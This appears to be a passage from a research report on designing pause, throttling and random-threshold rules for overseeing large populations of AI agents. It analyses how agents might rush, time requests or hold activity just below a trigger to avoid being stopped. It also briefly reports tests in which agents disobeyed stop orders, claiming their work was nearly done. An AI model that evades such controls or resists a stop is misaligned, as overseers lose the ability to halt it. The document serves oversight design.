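|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 8,300 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| 171 | 8,513 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
| 240 | 8,720 | 0.100 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.841 | 0.805 |

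Drawing the threshold at random lowers the share of agents needed to tip the population into a rush from 24 percent to about 17 percent. Randomness raises small chances of a pause and lowers large ones, and agents with a lot to lose from a pause respond to the small chances. Like secrecy, it discourages rushing only among agents who would lose less than twice as much from a pause as from rushing.

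Agents that can forecast the total also rush more often under the random threshold. In the earlier example, they had reason to rush once the half-hour forecast passed about 9,360, which happens in nearly 6 percent of hours. With the random threshold, they have reason to rush once it passes about 9,000, which happens in 12 percent of hours.

Much of the damage comes from setting the range too low. If the overseer raised it to between 9,300 and 11,300, the rate of false pauses would return to 2.3 percent, and tipping the population would take about 27 percent of the agents, slightly more than with the fixed threshold. Agents with the half-hour forecast would still rush a little more often than before. The rule would also miss some real surges. An hour with 10,800 actions, which the fixed threshold would always stop, would not trigger a pause one time in four.

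### Agents that wait for the last safe moment

Randomness is more useful against agents that can act within seconds and would rather wait as long as they safely can, perhaps to keep watching a price or finish one more check. Suppose the agents see a live count and the pause starts the moment the count passes the threshold. If the overseer has published a threshold of 10,000, the agents can carry on as normal until the count reaches 9,900 and then all act together. If each of 1,000 agents has three actions ready, 3,000 actions would arrive almost at once, and a stop signal that took a few seconds to reach the agents could come too late to prevent most of those actions.

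With the random threshold, an agent that waits until 9,900 may find that the pause came at 9,300. Once the count n has reached 9,000 without a pause, the chance that the pause arrives within the next 100 actions is

100 / (11,000 − n)

The chance that the next 100 actions trigger the pause is 5 percent at 9,000, 10 percent at 10,000 and 20 percent at 10,500. Suppose that each agent gains 1 by waiting for another 100 actions and loses 10 if the pause comes before it has acted. The agents will then wait until the count reaches 10,000. Half of the draws are lower than that, so the pause comes first in half of the hours that would otherwise have reached 10,000. The agents would make a last-minute rush in about 1.1 percent of hours, compared with 2.9 percent under the fixed threshold.

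The advantage disappears if the agents have more to lose. For an agent that would lose more than 20, even the 5 percent risk at the bottom of the range is too much, so 9,000 becomes the last safe point. About 16 percent of ordinary hours reach 9,000, so the random draw would then cause more than five times as many last-minute rushes as the fixed threshold. Agents that would lose different amounts will act at different counts, which at least spreads out the burst.

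Stock exchanges use random timing to deter similar behaviour. When Deutsche Börse interrupts trading in a volatile security, traders can enter, change or delete orders for an auction, which generally ends at a random moment after a minimum duration. If traders knew the exact closing time, one of them could place or withdraw a large order just before it and leave the others no time to respond, but with a random ending, a trader who waits may miss the close.

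The exchange randomizes when the interruption ends, not the price that starts it. If the likely auction price is still outside a wider range, the random ending does not apply, and the auction continues until staff end it by hand. Traders know all of this in advance except the exact second, so the example shows that a market can run on a public rule with an unpredictable part. It is weaker evidence for random thresholds, because a few seconds' uncertainty about when trading will resume matters much less to traders than uncertainty about whether it will stop.

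### Staying below a level that nobody knows

The agents in the earlier example each want to take 12 actions an hour, gain 1 from each action and lose 20 from a pause. If they could control their counts perfectly, they could settle on ten actions each under the fixed threshold.

Under the random threshold, the chance of a pause at a total of X is (X − 9,000)/2,000, for X between 9,000 and 11,000. If each agent takes nine actions, the total is 9,000 and there is no risk of a pause. One more action raises the chance of a pause by 1 in 2,000, so the agent that takes it gains 1 and loses 20/2,000, or 0.01, on average. The same is true of every further action up to 11,000, and beyond that a pause is certain anyway, so every agent does best to take all 12. The total is then 12,000, the pause is certain, and each agent ends up with 12 − 20, or −8, instead of the 9 it would have had if they had all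 stopped at nine.

Agents with a common goal count the loss to all 1,000, which is 20,000. For them, one more action gains 1 and adds 20,000/2,000, or 10, to the expected loss. They therefore stop at 9,000, and the overseer's log shows bunching just under 9,000 instead of just under 10,000. The random draw leads them to take 1,000 fewer actions an hour, but they still plan around the rule.

Both results assume that agents can control the total exactly. If the total varies with the usual standard deviation of 1,000, a random threshold changes little for agents with separate goals, because they had no reason to hold back under the fixed threshold either. A group with a common goal would lower its target average only from 7,960 actions an hour to about 7,720, because it was already leaving a margin below the trigger.

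An owner of only some of the agents is an intermediate case. Once the total is inside the range, an owner of more than 100 agents gains by holding them back, since 100 times 0.01 is 1. But if all the other agents take 12 actions, the total starts at 12,000, and the first 1,000 actions this owner gives up have no effect. The owner therefore needs about 184 agents to gain by holding any back, and at that size the best choice is to stop them all.

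With a random threshold, agents with separate goals will draw too much water from a shared reservoir, when a fixed and exact limit might have held them back. If the total is instead a warning sign, a group with a common goal still avoids setting off the warning, but does so by keeping the total lower than it would under a fixed threshold.

### Experiments with uncertain limits

Groups of people have responded to uncertain limits much as this calculation predicts. In a 2012 experiment with poker chips, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups coped well with uncertainty about how much they would lose by missing the target, but not with uncertainty about where the target was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails.

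They put 500 students into groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group, and each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a target, which averaged 150 in every version. Four versions used a random threshold with a public distribution. The players knew only the range when they bought their chips, and a computerised spinning wheel then picked the target.

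In theory, buying one more chip within the range is worthwhile only if the range is no more than 15.8 chips wide. If it is w chips wide, the extra chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, an expected saving of €15/w. A €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so 15/w must be at least 0.95.

| Target | Width of range | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
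|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18 percent |

With the range of 10, the six groups that were not certain to succeed each had at least a 30 percent chance. With the range of 20, every group failed. With the widest range, one group had a 7 percent chance of success, and most players bought either no chips or only the ten cheap ones.

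For the agents that want 12 actions, the same limit is 20/1, or 20 actions. Any wider range, such as 9,980 to 10,020, makes it pointless for an agent with a separate goal to hold back, and the range of 9,000 to 11,000 is a hundred times wider than the limit. An overseer who wanted only to break up tacit coordination among such agents could therefore use a narrow range and avoid most of the extra false pauses. The students could discuss targets and make pledges, which agents may not be able to do, but they played only one round for money. A population of agents that went through the same loss every few hours might learn to hold back.

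A known threshold can help a group that wants to stay within a limit. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that when crossing a threshold would be damaging enough, the danger itself in effect enforces the agreement to avoid it. Uncertainty about the threshold weakens this effect but does not eliminate it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none.

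Other experiments have used a shared pool of unknown size, which is closer to a limit on activity because players must restrain what they take. In each of 30 trials, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, had group members privately request points from a pool. The players all knew the uniform distribution from which the pool's size was drawn, and they received their requests only if the pool could cover the total. As the range of possible sizes widened, players overestimated the pool, asked for more and expected others to do the same. Players whose points were worth more money asked for fewer, apparently to even out the earnings.

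*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) lists possible reasons for the overestimates. People may take a wide range as a sign of a high average, or they may be too optimistic. But players don't need to make any mistake to ask for too much. *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* works out the stable requests in a game of this kind. If n players each want the highest average winnings and the pool is between a and b, each asks for b/(n + 1), provided these requests add up to at least a. With five players and a pool that averages 500, the results are:

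| Size of pool | Total requested | Chance that the pool covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 450 to 550 | 458 | 92 percent |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25 percent |
| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17 percent |

These players become greedy rather than cautious when uncertainty is large instead of small. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* reports two experiments with groups of five that support the main predictions of this kind of model. Larger groups should do much worse. If 1,000 players shared a pool of between 9,000 and 11,000 units, they would request about 10,989 in total and get nothing 99.5 percent of the time.

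AI agents may not make these calculations. Given a range of 9,000 to 11,000, an agent that reads instructions literally might take 9,000 as the limit, and one that treats a limit as an amount to use up might take 11,000.

### Why random checks work elsewhere

Random enforcement has worked well in other fields. The usual explanation is the inspection game, a model in which one party is tempted to break a rule and another can't check every time. Suppose a train ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. If inspectors check more than one journey in 20, buying a ticket is cheaper on average. But if passengers know which journeys will be checked, they will buy tickets only for those. The inspectors therefore need to choose journeys unpredictably, but they can announce how often they check without weakening the deterrent.

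*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a field experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which some police stations put their drunk-driving checkpoints at the single best location and others rotated them at random among the three best. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Although the fixed checkpoints were at the best location, after two weeks they were catching slightly fewer drunk drivers than the rotating ones, apparently because drivers had learned to take other roads.

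In both cases, the person who breaks the rule is penalized, whereas a pause stops every agent, whatever it did. Random checks on individual owners would still tie each penalty to the owner's conduct, but a random threshold for the whole population doesn't.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considers when an authority should announce exactly what it will check. Suppose the police can watch one mile of a ten-mile road. If they don't reveal which mile, a driver who speeds has a one-in-ten chance of being fined on any given mile. If that is enough to deter speeding, secrecy makes the whole road safer. If it isn't, drivers speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce the mile and keep at least that one safe. Lazear applies this to school tests and concludes that pupils who find learning hard need to know exactly what a test requires.

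A fixed threshold resembles the announced mile because it puts the whole loss of 20 on the one action that crosses it. A random threshold spreads the same loss over 2,000 actions at 0.01 each, which is too little to restrain an agent with a separate goal. For a group with a common goal, the loss per action is 1,000 times as large, so it still restrains the group when spread out.

### Announced crackdowns and random measures

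The overseer could also draw strict periods at random and announce them in advance. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, explain why this can deter more crime than uniform enforcement. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, nobody is certain to be caught and there are 50 crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each kind, there are 25. In their model, the police never need more than two levels of enforcement.

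They tested the theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003, using records of about 6.5 million cars. The police announced some checks beforehand, on a schedule they tried to make as random as possible. On the two main motorways, an announcement raised a driver's chance of driving past a radar check from 1–2 percent to 20–24 percent. The announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5 to 19 percent, depending on the road and the statistical method.

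Crackdowns work only if people can't easily move to places or times with lighter enforcement. To avoid the Belgian crackdowns, drivers would have had to take slow country roads or, in many cases, travel hours earlier or later. AI agents often lose almost nothing by postponing an action, so if the overseer announced a threshold of 9,000 for today and 11,000 for tomorrow, much of today's work would move to tomorrow. The idea suits separate marketplaces better, provided owners can't easily transfer agents between them. Comparing strict and lenient marketplaces would also show how much the agents respond to the threshold. Eeckhout and colleagues used the Belgian announcements in this way to estimate the effect of additional enforcement.

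An overseer could also keep the threshold fixed and choose at random what the rule counts. Jeremy Bentham proposed something similar for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who can't predict the questions have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier and neglects the other. If the employer commits to choosing at random, after the work is done, which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk puts similar effort into both. An overseer could likewise announce that each hour's total will cover either payments or messages, chosen at random, so that agents can't safely shift activity from one to the other.

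The worker bears more risk under this scheme and has to be paid for it, so randomness isn't always the better choice. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge to exploit or cares too little about risk, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. For AI agents, the main doubt is whether they care enough about risk. The agents in the running example weigh only average gains and losses, and if real agents do the same, uncertainty alone won't make them spread their effort.

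### More pauses, and proof of a fair draw

In the running example, the random threshold causes about seven false pauses a week instead of four if the range stays centred on 10,000. Each false pause stops 1,000 agents for two hours. The overseer can avoid the increase by raising the range, but this lets more surges through. A narrower range reduces both problems. With a range of 9,800 to 10,200, false pauses are barely more frequent than with a fixed threshold of 10,000, but a group with a common goal then has to give up only 200 actions to be safe from a pause.

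Owners may also see the results as arbitrary. The rule might pause an agent that takes 9,300 actions in an hour on Monday and let one take 10,700 in an hour on Tuesday. If an owner misses a deadline because of Monday's pause, the explanation is that the threshold drawn that day was low. People accept chance in tax audits and ticket inspections partly because someone who has done nothing wrong loses little from a check, but a pause can disrupt a well-behaved agent's work as much as any other agent's.

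That makes it important to prove that each draw was fair. Publishing old draws is safe because they can't be used to predict the next one, and after a month anyone could check that about 700 draws were spread evenly over the range. That check would not expose an overseer who chose a single low threshold to stop a competitor's agents. A cryptographic fingerprint published in advance wouldn't either, because it proves only that the threshold wasn't changed later, not that it was chosen at random.

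A stronger method uses a published formula to calculate the threshold from two inputs. Before the hour begins, the overseer publishes the fingerprint of a long secret string, which is the first input. A public source that the overseer doesn't control, such as a service that issues a new random number every minute, then supplies the second. The agents can't calculate the threshold without the string, and the overseer can't steer it because they committed to the string before the public number appeared. When the hour is over, the overseer releases the string so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The rule must also specify what happens if the overseer fails to release the string, since an overseer who disliked a draw could otherwise claim to have lost it.

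## Slowing agents in steps or stopping them all at once

All the rules considered so far end in a hard stop. Graduated throttling instead slows activity in steps or continuously as the total rises. Both published proposals for AI agents include it. It should give agents less reason to rush, because rushing is worthwhile when p × L > c, and a small slowdown should have a small L.

### Ten small losses instead of one large one

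Suppose a waiting agent loses 10 when the overseer pauses it at 10,000 actions, and the overseer replaces that pause with ten bands of increasing slowness, in each of which a waiting agent loses 1. The bands begin at 9,100, 9,300 and so on up to 10,900 actions. An agent that rushes still loses 1. Even an agent certain that the total would reach a particular band would lose no more in that band by waiting than it would by rushing, so no single band gives it a reason to rush.

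But one rush can put an agent's work ahead of all ten bands, so the agent has to add up the losses from all of them. In an ordinary hour, a waiting agent loses an average of 0.41 under the bands, compared with 0.23 under the single pause. The random threshold between 9,000 and 11,000 gives the same average loss as the bands, because ten evenly spaced losses of 1 average out to the same as a single loss of 10 that is equally likely to fall at any of those levels. About 17 percent of the agents are therefore again enough to tip the population, instead of 24 percent.

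Crossing the first band can also prompt agents to rush. The total passes 9,100 in about 14 percent of ordinary hours, and in those hours it crosses two more bands on average. An agent that has just lost 1 can therefore expect to lose 2 more, so rushing becomes worthwhile if it can finish its work before the total reaches the later bands.

Splitting the loss works better when a short delay causes much less than its proportional share of the loss from a long one. A two-hour pause may cause a loss of 10 because the agent misses a deadline, while a delay of a few minutes may cause almost none. If the first five bands each add a loss of 0.2 and the last five each add 1.8, the sum is still 10, but the average loss in an ordinary hour drops to 0.15. Agents that watch the count then have a reason to rush only when the total reaches the second band, and they gain very little by rushing.

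Steps also discourage a last-minute rush. In the earlier example, agents gained 1 by waiting for another 100 actions and lost 10 if the pause came first. With ten equal bands, they can lose only 1 when the next band starts, so they gain nothing by all acting just before it.

A slowdown that makes agents queue gives them a new reason to ask early. Suppose the overseer lets through 10,000 actions an hour and the agents request 11,000. At the end of the hour, 1,000 requests are waiting, which take six minutes to clear. Agents that expect a six-minute wait may start asking six minutes before they need to. That moves roughly 1,100 more requests into the hour, and the wait grows to nearly 13 minutes. If the overseer refuses excess requests instead of queueing them, asking early no longer secures a place in line.

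### Refusing requests at random

Computer networks have long had to slow many senders at once. A gateway passes packets of data between networks and queues them when they arrive faster than it can send them on. In the simplest design, the gateway accepts every packet until the queue is full and then drops any that arrive. Many senders lose packets at about the same time and slow down together, which wastes capacity.

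Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, proposed a gateway that starts dropping packets at random before the queue is full. It keeps a smoothed average of the queue's length, so that a short burst doesn't count as congestion. Below a lower level it drops nothing, and from an upper level onwards it drops everything. Between the two, the basic chance that it drops a packet is

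maximum × (average − lower level) / (upper level − lower level)

In the running example, the number of requests in the past hour can replace the average queue. If the levels are 9,000 and 11,000 and the maximum is 0.5, a total of 10,000 requests gives 0.5 × 1,000/2,000, or 0.25.

| Requests in the past hour | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| 9,000 or fewer | 0 |
| 9,500 | 12.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 25 percent |
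| 10,500 | 37.5 percent |
| Just under 11,000 | 50 percent |
| 11,000 or more | 100 percent |

Slowing starts in about 16 percent of ordinary hours, seven times as often as the original rule causes a pause, but it is far milder. If every request in an hour faced the refusal rate for that hour's total, the throttle would refuse between 2 and 3 percent of ordinary requests. The original rule stops all work for two hours after about every 44 hours of work, or slightly over 4 percent of the time.

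Agents also gain less by acting early. An agent that makes its request when the total is 9,500 instead of 10,000 lowers its chance of refusal by 12.5 percentage points. Rushing is therefore worthwhile only if a refusal would set the agent back more than eight times as much as rushing does. But at 11,000 the chance of refusal jumps from 50 to 100 percent, so an agent still has a strong reason to act just before the total reaches 11,000.

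Random refusals suit a population of agents that tends to act alike. A pause stops all 1,000 agents at the same moment, while a 25 percent refusal rate affects only some of them at any one time, even if they are all copies of one model. Senders are also refused roughly in proportion to their share of the traffic, so an owner whose agents send many extra requests will get more refusals.

Floyd and Jacobson wanted the gateway to space its refusals evenly, since a cluster of them could make several senders slow down together. So they divide the basic chance of refusal, b, by 1 − n × b, where n is the number of packets accepted since the last refusal. If b is 0.25, the chance rises from 25 percent to 33, 50 and finally 100 percent, so the gateway never accepts more than three packets in a row. The correction raises the overall share of refusals to 40 percent, so b would have to be lower to refuse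 only a quarter. It also makes some refusals predictable, so an overseer who suspects that agents are timing their requests should probably leave it out and tolerate some clustering.

The main weakness of random early detection is that it relies on senders to slow down. Internet software of the time cut its sending rate sharply after losing a single packet, but nothing guarantees that an AI agent will do the same. Floyd and Jacobson cite simulations of an earlier, cruder version of the method in which misbehaving senders got about 75 percent more data through than those following the standard rules. Network engineers also found the levels hard to set, because the right values depend on the number of connections and amount of traffic.

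### Agents that keep asking

Agents can defeat a throttle by retrying the actions it refuses. Suppose they retry each refused action immediately, making up to three attempts in all, and every attempt counts toward the total. If they originally request 9,500 actions, the throttle refuses 12.5 percent, and the retries raise the total to about 10,800. At that total it refuses 46 percent, which causes more retries, and the total soon passes 11,000, where the throttle refuses everything. With these settings, the same thing happens whenever the original total is above 9,000, so the throttle is in effect a hard stop at 9,000. Counting each action once, however many times an agent attempts it, prevents this.

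Google's *Handling Overload*, a guide to protecting computer services from too many requests, describes two limits on retries. A client (a program that sends requests) tries each request at most three times, and retries can make up no more than 10 percent of its traffic. In the worst case, the first limit alone would let traffic grow to almost three times its original level, but the two together hold it to about 1.1 times. A server can also reply that it is overloaded and that the client should not retry.

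Google's clients also slow themselves down through a method called adaptive throttling. Each client counts the requests it tried to make in the last two minutes and how many the server accepted. It then blocks a new request before sending it, with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

With K = 2, a client blocks no requests while the server accepts at least half of them. If the server accepts only 40 of 100, the client blocks about 20 percent and sends about 80. If the client doubles its attempts to 200 and the server still accepts only 40, the client blocks about 60 percent and again sends about 80. Making more attempts therefore doesn't let the client send more, because blocked attempts still count as requests.

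A lower K makes clients hold back requests sooner. With K = 1.1, the server refuses only about one request for every ten it accepts. Google generally prefers K = 2, which wastes more of the server's capacity but lets clients detect sooner that an overload has ended.

For AI agents, this method would have to run outside the individual agents, such as at the point where an owner's traffic enters the marketplace. Google warns that it may not work for clients that send requests only occasionally, and an agent taking eight actions an hour would send none in most two-minute periods. An owner with 250 such agents would send about 67 requests every two minutes, which is enough for the method to work on their combined traffic. Running it at the entry point would also keep it out of the agents' control.

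Google's servers refuse the least important requests first. Each request belongs to one of four classes. When a customer has used up its quota, the server refuses requests in one class only if it is already refusing everything in the classes below. A similar rule for AI agents could protect the urgent work that might otherwise start a rush. But if the agents had different owners, each owner would be tempted to label everything urgent, so the overseer would have to limit how much urgent work each could claim.

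### Separate levels for starting and ending a slowdown

If the same level starts and ends a slowdown, small changes in the total can switch the slowdown on and off repeatedly. For example, if agents are slowed whenever the total is above 10,000, a total near that level that moves up or down by 30 each minute could cross it several times in a quarter of an hour. Each time the slowdown lifts, waiting agents also have good reason to act before it returns.

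The queue can cause the same problem. If 300 requests are waiting when slowing ends at 9,900, releasing them together takes the total to 10,200 and slowing begins again. If slowing ends at 9,500 instead, the total reaches 9,800 and normal work can continue. The gap between the levels where slowing starts and ends should therefore be larger than the ordinary minute-to-minute variation plus the backlog that the overseer releases at once, but a very wide gap would slow the agents for longer than necessary.

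A gap is much less necessary when the refusal rate rises smoothly from zero. When the total goes from 9,000 to 9,001, the chance of refusal increases by only 0.025 percentage points, so repeated crossings hardly matter. Separate levels are most useful for steps with a large effect.

### What graduated limits did in markets

The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 80A, known as the collar, used one level to start a restriction and another to end it. Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, describe how it worked from 1990. The rule applied to index arbitrage, in which traders profit from price differences between shares and futures on a share index. If the Dow Jones index fell 50 points below its previous close, arbitrage orders to sell shares could go through only at a price above the last different one. A similar restriction applied to buying after a 50-point rise. The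 restrictions ended when the index returned to within 25 points of that close, or at the end of the day.

The collar came on 68 times between August 1990 and December 1993, and it came on twice in the same day only once. Having separate levels for switching on and off should prevent frequent switching, although nobody can observe how often the collar would have switched with a single level.

Overdahl and McMillan compared 39 of these occasions with 27 earlier days on which the Dow had moved just as far. Under the collar, index arbitrage fell to less than a third of the expected amount, and arbitrage for customers fell to less than 7 percent. Share and futures prices still moved together, though differences between them took longer to disappear, possibly because dealers could see futures prices and adjust their own without waiting for arbitrage orders.

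The collar was meant to keep volatility in the futures market from spreading to shares, and researchers disagree about how well it worked. *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets* (Goldstein, 2015) found that it reduced share price volatility within the day by a small but statistically significant amount, and by less in falling markets than in rising ones. *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage* (Ergun, 2009) found it ineffective at separating the two markets. Similarly, an overseer who throttles one kind of action, such as payments, could see the number of payments drop sharply while the agents achieve the same result in some other way.

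Limits on single stocks combine a restriction with a halt. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and quickly recovered, the market-wide breaker failed to stop steep falls in individual stocks. The SEC responded with circuit breakers for single stocks, according to *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a paper on trading halts. From 2013, exchanges replaced these with limit up-limit down. For most of the day, shares in large companies can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. Trading continues inside that band and stops for five minutes only if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds.

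An overseer of AI agents could copy the 15-second condition by slowing agents as soon as the total passes a set level and stopping them only if it stays above that level. A brief burst would then cause no pause. But the slowdown would let agents know that a pause may be coming, so the wait before the pause should be too short for them to rush.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) compares a restriction with a full stop in a simulated market of 1,000 traders. Mistaken sell orders pushed down the price of a stock worth 10,000. The price limit let trading continue but moved any order outside a permitted range to the edge of that range. The circuit breaker stopped all orders for a time. With a range of 100 around the price 10,000 time steps earlier, the stock fell by an average of 315 under both rules. With a range of 20 around the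 price 2,000 steps earlier, it fell by an average of 302 under the price limit and 207 under the circuit breaker.

The price limit did worse because unsold orders stayed in the market for 10,000 steps. As the permitted range moved down with the price, sell orders piled up at one level after another and later blocked the recovery. When Mizuta and Yagi cancelled orders outside the range instead of moving them to its edge, the gap between 302 and 207 almost disappeared. With a range of 100 and the same 2,000 steps, cancelling closed less than half the gap. An overseer who delays agents' actions could likewise create a backlog that outlasts the surge, so cancelling old requests may be better. The simulated traders did not rush to act before the restrictions, so the result can't show which rule would provoke more rushing.

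### How far apart to set the levels

A second level close to the first can make agents rush before the first is reached, as may have happened in China in 2016. The table extends the earlier example to several spacings between the two levels. In that example, passing the second level stops work for the rest of the day, and each agent loses another 100.

| Second level | Share of ordinary pauses that also reach it | Rushing agents needed to tip the population |
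|---|---|---|
| None | None | 240 |
| 12,000 | 0.1 percent | 230 |
| 11,000 | 6 percent | 131 |
| 10,500 | 27 percent | 20 |
| 10,200 | 61 percent | None |

With the second level at 12,000, agents can almost ignore it. At 10,200, rushing is worthwhile even if nobody else does it.

Floyd and Jacobson's rule of thumb is to set the upper level to at least twice the lower one, because the average queue can repeatedly swing up to the upper level if the two are too close. That ratio makes little sense for a total that normally stays near 8,000, but the reasoning is useful. They want the gap to be larger than the typical rise in the average before senders can respond. If a rush raises the hourly total by 50 a minute and agents take ten minutes to react to a slowdown, the total rises by 500 in the meantime, so levels less than 500 apart would give the slowdown no time to work.

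The backlog from a pause can also push activity up to the next level when the agents restart. A two-hour pause delays about 16,000 ordinary actions. If a quarter of these arrive in the first hour afterwards, on top of the usual 8,000, the total for that hour is 12,000. The throttle should therefore stay on when a pause ends, or the backlog could trigger a longer stop even though no agent is rushing and nothing is wrong.

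### When a hard stop is still right

Slowing agents gives the overseer more time but doesn't end the danger. If the throttle rejects a fraction r of requests and the agents keep sending requests at the same rate, the work takes 1/(1 − r) times as long. An attack that needs 2,000 actions takes 12 minutes at 10,000 actions an hour, and 24 minutes if the throttle rejects half the requests. The extra 12 minutes helps only if someone can find and stop the attack in that time. When the harm happens faster than people can respond, a hard stop is the better choice.

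A throttle also lets through some of the actions it is meant to guard against. If it refuses half of all requests at random, an agent that tries up to three times will succeed seven times out of eight. That may be acceptable for messages, but a payment or deletion may be impossible to reverse.

The case for a hard stop is also stronger if the agents can adapt to each band. If they can still do what they want at half speed, they may stay in the slow band. Agents can also learn where the levels are much more easily from bands than from pauses. In the running example, slowing starts in about 27 ordinary hours a week, while the original rule causes only four pauses. Agents with a common goal could use this experience to hold their total at whichever level suits them. A hard stop keeps agents from continuing above its threshold, though they can still stay just below it.

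### A combined design

An overseer can slow reversible actions and reserve hard stops for dangerous actions and extreme totals. The design below uses the running example and counts each requested action once, so retries don't raise the total.

| Total in the past hour | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9,000 | All actions go ahead | About 84 percent of ordinary hours are unaffected |
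| Above 9,000 | The throttle refuses reversible actions at random, at a rate that rises to 50 percent at 11,000 and then stays there | Agents gain little by acting just before any level, and they don't all slow down together |
| Above 10,000 | Irreversible actions stop until the total falls below 9,000 | A throttle would let some of them through, and the gap prevents repeated switching |
| Above 12,000 | All outward actions stop at once, and a person decides when to restart | The total is far outside the ordinary range, and slowing has not brought it down |

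Ordinary traffic would pass 12,000 about once every three and a half years. Even if each agent lost 100 in a full stop, about 560 agents would have to be rushing before the risk of that stop gave the rest a reason to rush too. Under the original rule, 240 rushing agents were enough, with a loss of only 10 each.

Agents that take irreversible actions still face a known threshold at 10,000, so they have a reason to rush. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give people and other agents more time to respond. Here, irreversible actions could take effect 15 minutes after the request, and the overseer could cancel any still waiting when the total passed 10,000. Agents could then no longer escape the stop by acting in the last few minutes.

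The overseer could also refuse requests mainly from the owners responsible for the surge. Google sets a quota for each customer so that, when a service is overloaded, only customers over their quota receive errors. With similar quotas, an owner whose agents rushed would receive most of the refusals, while agents working at their normal pace would lose little by waiting.

This design gives up some protection in return for fewer stops. If a dangerous surge of reversible actions reached 11,500, the original rule would halt it at the end of the hour, but the throttle would only halve it. An overseer who can't tolerate that should lower the level for the full stop and accept more false pauses.

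## Making a pause cost the agents less

An agent has a reason to rush when p × L exceeds c. Secret and random thresholds change what agents know about p, and they help least when L is large. The overseer can also lower L, raise c, or make sure that agents gain nothing by acting early.

Suppose the pause loss of 10 in the running example has four parts: 5 for a missed deadline, 3 for restarting work, 1 for a lost place in the queue and 1 for the delay itself. The table shows what happens if the overseer removes the first three in turn while c stays at 1.

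| What the overseer protects | L | Rushing agents needed to tip the population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 240 |
| Deadlines | 5 | About 390 |
| Deadlines and unfinished work | 2 | About 670 |
| Deadlines, unfinished work and queue places | 1 | No number is enough |

When L is 1, an agent that waits loses 0.84 on average even if all the others rush, which is less than the 1 it would lose by rushing. An agent that is certain of a pause only breaks even by rushing, so a live count or a good forecast no longer sets off a rush either. Pauses would again occur in one hour out of 44. Lowering L to c is enough, so the overseer doesn't have to eliminate the loss from a pause entirely.

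### Keeping work, places and deadlines

A pause can leave unfinished work intact. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model. To send an email, for example, a model produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends it. An overseer can therefore have these programs hold back requests that would affect the outside world while the agents keep reading and drafting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to let operators redirect an agent partway through a job without ending the job.

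If the overseer has to stop the models as well, the program should save each agent's instructions, working history and files, along with a list of the outward actions already completed. Without that list, an agent might pay the same supplier twice when it resumes. The agent should also check for anything that changed during the pause, such as an expired price quote.

Saving agents' work might also make them more willing to stop. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, agents that disobeyed stop orders often said their work was nearly done, which matters less if the work will still be there in two hours. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling agents that their work will be saved changes what they do.

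How far deadlines need to be extended after a pause depends on the order in which the marketplace handles requests. A two-hour pause holds up about 16,000 requests. If the marketplace then handles 10,000 an hour while 8,000 new ones arrive, the backlog takes eight hours to clear. If it handles requests strictly in order of arrival, none is more than two hours late, so extending deadlines by the length of the pause is enough. Requests made after the restart also need the extension until the backlog is gone, because the earliest of them still wait about 1.6 hours. If new requests could jump ahead, one made at the start of the pause might be ten hours late.

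To stop agents from joining the queue before they need to, the marketplace could let each agent hold places only for its usual eight requests an hour.

Agents also need to know how work will restart. If an agent loses 100 in the one pause in ten that lasts all day, and 1 in each of the others, L averages 10.9, which is no improvement on the original 10. The overseer should publish the order and rate of restart and, where possible, the latest time. When a person has to investigate first, the overseer can't promise a time but can promise to extend deadlines for as long as the investigation takes. The overseer should put all this in the agents' instructions, because an agent that doesn't know its work is safe will act as if L were still 10.

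### Collecting requests instead of refusing them

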